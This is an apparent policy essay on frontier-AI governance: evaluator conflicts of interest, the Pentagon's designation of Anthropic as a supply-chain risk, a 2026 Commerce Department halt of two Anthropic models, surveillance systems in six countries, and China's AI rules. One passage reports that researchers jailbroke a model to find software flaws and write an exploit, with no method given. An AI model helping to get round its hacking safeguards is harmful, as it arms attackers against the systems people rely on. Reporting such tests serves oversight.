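Critics also claim that the outside bodies that would check AI companies are too close to Anthropic. The American Conservative says that METR, an evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It says the foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. It also says that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

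When Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky left the foundation before joining Anthropic, so he no longer decides its grants. Anthropic announced in 2021 that the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in the company. His investment is arguably a more direct conflict of interest than Karnofsky's marriage to Amodei.

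METR's link to the foundation is less direct. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that received Open Philanthropy grants in 2022. In 2024 METR was promised $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. METR answers the charge by noting that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

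Amodei's reply is mainly about the design of the law. He wrote in November that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", and that evaluators could come from the government or from private bodies it licenses. If Congress chose government evaluators, METR's donors would not matter. But his reply does not address the evaluators Anthropic has already chosen.

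METR takes no fees, but it belongs to the same small social world as the people it evaluates. Accenture is outside that world, but $200 million a year is a strong reason to keep a client happy. METR also investigated OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, after the Hugging Face attack, and an evaluator biased towards Anthropic might be too lenient with Anthropic and too harsh with OpenAI. None of these links shows that METR has reported anything falsely.

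An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce the problem of fees. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

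The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their evaluators, much like the old system in Gujarat. In June, Anthropic suggested that someone else should assign evaluators to companies, which is closer to the new system. Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A second team could at least rerun the same tests.

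Social ties are harder to remove. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, Duncan (2026) makes a rough calculation for the San Francisco Bay Area. If an engineer works with perhaps 600 people in a decade, and each of them has worked with 600 others, that makes 360,000 people, about as many engineers as the region has. Duncan admits that this ignores shared colleagues, but concludes that oversight drawn from such a group is "independent in name only".

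A law could require evaluators to disclose their investments and close relationships, bar them from evaluating companies where they have either, and stop them from taking a job with a developer soon after evaluating it. It could also license evaluators from universities and other countries. But if the conflict-of-interest rules excluded most of the people who understand frontier models, there might be too few evaluators.

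## Whether states take control of AI without safety laws

A government can intervene in AI development without having passed safety laws. In 2026 the United States had no federal law on the safety of frontier models, but that year the government barred Anthropic from military work and, for 18 days, forced the company's two most advanced models off the market. Both times, officials used laws that Congress had passed for other purposes.

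### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "all lawful use". After Anthropic refused, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products and told contractors not to use them in military work.

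Any customer can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The designation went further by restricting what other companies could use and by putting an American developer in a category meant for national security threats.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. One of the laws concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert military systems. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under this law was unlawful. She wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a saboteur (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

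The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The two judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", like the words around it in the law, should mean something deceptive or subversive.

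National Law Review points out that, on the majority's reading, the government could designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay or send them updates. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026)), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic from its own work,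 but the ruling does not bar the company from working with the rest of the government.

This is a limited example of a state taking control of AI, since Anthropic kept its two restrictions, went on training models, and by the summer was earning several times as much as at the start of the year. The precedent matters more than the damage to the company because, if the ruling stands, the government can use existing law to penalise a developer for making its model more cautious than officials would like. Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

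### The executive order and the June halt

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

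The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing AI. This clause governs only how that section is interpreted. The order leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of them to require a licence.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected partners who defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality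 at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, though anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

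According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used either to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

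Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and withdrew it on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research.

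None of those promises was a legal condition of lifting the order, but other developers had seen what happened to the company that did not satisfy officials at once. On the day of the partial exemption, a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The June order's framework was still voluntary, but refusing to take part now looked much riskier.

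The halt was closer to central control than to safety regulation because it applied to one company, officials kept the letter secret, and they did not have to show that a listed hazard existed. The company could have gone to court, but its best products would have stayed off the market during the litigation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the halt took this form partly because there was no safety law. It argues that one-off private orders may be the only tool the department has unless the government is willing to consider broader rules.

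### How advocates of rapid building reacted

Dean Ball, despite his work on the administration's AI Action Plan, called the order "simply cartoonish". He could not tell whether officials were attacking Anthropic or had taken an extreme view of national security. According to Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* (2026), he found it baffling that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using an American model. Ball objected to the decision even though he thought the executive probably had the authority to make it. He added that officials might have accidentally created the first restriction on recursive self-improvement by locking foreign researchers out of the model.

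Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst who has long opposed AI regulation, called the order outrageous. He thought many people would be tempted to say that Anthropic had brought it on itself by asking for controls, but told them to judge the order on its merits. He saw it as part of a wider "centralization of control over advanced computation", along with the National Security Agency's new role and talk of the government taking shares in AI companies.

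David Sacks defended the order, saying that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. He added that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as dangerous enough to need regulation. The two sides' accounts leave it unclear exactly what officials asked for. If they wanted every jailbreak fixed, Anthropic could not have complied, because all existing safeguards have weaknesses. Two months later Sacks warned that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". He could distinguish a single response to a particular flaw from a permanent queue for approval, but the June order still required an official's permission, which is the feature of licensing he objects to, and it lacked the published criteria that even a licensing office would have.

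Ball made the sharpest accusation of inconsistency, against Andreessen. President Biden had required frontier developers to tell the government about their safety practices, and Ball said Andreessen had called that an existential threat to American AI. Now, Ball wrote, Andreessen approved of worldwide export controls on AI models as long as they hurt people he disliked. Ball asked him whether he supported such controls. This is a critic's version of Andreessen's view. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes an ironic post in which Andreessen praised the order and the large compliance industry that regulation could bring, joked that earlier regulators would have banned horse-drawn carriages, and reached no conclusion. Such mockery is compatible with opposing the order, but it is much milder than what he had said about Biden's reporting rule, which never took a model off the market.

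Not everyone who wants much stronger limits on AI welcomed the order either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, said he could not tell whether it would turn out well, and disliked that it singled out one company. His colleague Nate Soares concluded that a ban on superintelligence could arrive just as suddenly.

### The 2024 meetings

Andreessen's hostility to Biden's policy came partly from meetings that he and Ben Horowitz had with administration officials in May 2024, which he described after that year's election in interviews with the journalists Bari Weiss and Ross Douthat. By his account, the officials foresaw two or three AI companies under government control, said the government would shield them from competition, and advised the two investors not to fund AI start-ups. When he objected that nobody could ban mathematics, they replied that the government had classified whole areas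 of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with AI. He and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024.

The administration's published policy was different. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share their safety test results, but it did not limit who could train a model. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. That advice would make little sense if the government planned to reserve AI for three companies. Officials may have said things in private that they would not publish. Or someone may have made a prediction that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier training, which two investors in start-ups mistook for a policy.

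Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, it doesn't show that safety laws lead to state control. Congress had not passed a safety law, and Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day back in office. For part of June 2026, Trump's administration decided which organisations could use the most capable American model. That was closer to what Andreessen says he was told in 2024 than anything the Biden administration did in public.

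### State AI systems in six countries

Governments can also use AI to control people without controlling the companies that make it. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems:

| System | Where | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading car number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in the street |
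| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifying people as military targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flagging people to the police as threats |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face recognition |

The researchers used official documents, technical audits, leaked material and investigative reporting to trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea and public justification to testing, oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that help a government act in an authoritarian way, such as weak oversight or the use of ordinary administrative records for policing. They had expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both, in varying combinations.

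The governments or companies behind four of the six systems explicitly justified them on grounds of public safety or law enforcement. The exceptions were SlimmeCheck and Sfera. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Russia's law on biometric data did not stop this, because it exempts the security services and the police.

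This finding gives some support to Thiel's warning about the slogan "peace and safety". But here "safety" meant protection from criminals, terrorists and enemies. Officials did not need to invoke any danger from AI, so they could still justify new camera networks this way in a country that rejected every AI safety law.

The American case also gives reason to doubt that spreading AI among many owners protects people. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities, and many belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. Private owners share recordings with the police informally, which has let federal agencies get round state limits on the data. With so many owners, it is unclear who is responsible for misuse, and no single decision can end it.

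Sania and colleagues chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information, and left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later research. Their six cases therefore can't show how often state AI becomes oppressive. Amsterdam formally abandoned SlimmeCheck after audits found it was biased, while the Xinjiang platform was still expanding.

### China's rules and its discretion

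China has had binding AI rules for longer than any American state. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national measures. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must test their own models on at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and on a second set it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

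China's rules for generative AI are general, published and even numerical, and they have not merged AI development into a single project. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. The rules differ from safety rules proposed elsewhere in the hazards they list. They require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the country's image. The Dossier warns that regulators will decide which opinions a model may express, and Chinese regulators already do this.

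Officials also have powers that do not depend on the AI rules. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York against regulators' wishes, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, which stayed out of the stores for about 18 months. A Chinese company can sue a government agency, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, so a lawsuit offers little protection against a decision the leadership supports. The Xinjiang platform dates from 2016, years before the rules on generative AI, and those rules do not restrain it because they cover services offered to the public.

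China is therefore poor evidence that safety rules create tyranny, because its government had unchecked power before it had AI rules. It better supports the more modest warning that a government without checks will use AI rules as another instrument of power. Adopting China's testing quotas would not give the United States China's courts, but a statute that defined hazards vaguely and provided only weak judicial review would move it some way towards the Chinese system.

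### Whether more legal power would make it worse

The American episodes can also be interpreted in the opposite way. If officials did this much with laws written for other purposes, they might do far more with a law written to let them block AI models. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argues that Anthropic directly asked for the halt. In the passage Gyges quotes from Amodei's June essay, Amodei asks for a power to block models together with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order lacked those protections. But a critic can reply that a company that asks for both cannot stop a government from taking the power without the protections.

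The Pentagon case strengthens this argument. Congress defined supply chain risk in the 2018 act, and two judges read one word of the definition, "manipulate", broadly enough to cover a safeguard. Judges who defer to the Pentagon on that word might well defer to the Commerce Department on "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Time limits might not help much either, since a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could use the FRONTIER Act to keep its model off the market for much longer than the 18 days of the June halt.

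However, the Secretary would have to produce evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's finding that much weaker models could write the same exploit would have been a strong defence. The FRONTIER Act would not have changed the Pentagon dispute, because that dispute was about what a military supplier may refuse to do.

The effect of a safety law therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces the older powers or adds to them. Suppose officials misuse their existing powers to block a model once every four years. If a new law left those powers in place and was misused equally often, wrongful blocks would double. If it replaced them and courts stopped half of the attempts to misuse it, wrongful blocks would fall by half. The FRONTIER Act would replace the old powers only in part, since officials could still use export controls for other stated reasons.

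Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, assumed in June that the federal government would regulate AI developers aggressively. He thought the open question was whether Congress would have a role or there would be "just opaque executive action" (*Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026)). Congress could limit such action without creating an AI regulator. It could amend the 2018 procurement act so that "manipulate" requires a hostile motive, as Judge Henderson thought it already did, and decide whether remote use of a model counts as an export. People who oppose every AI safety bill because they fear state control have good reason to support both measures.
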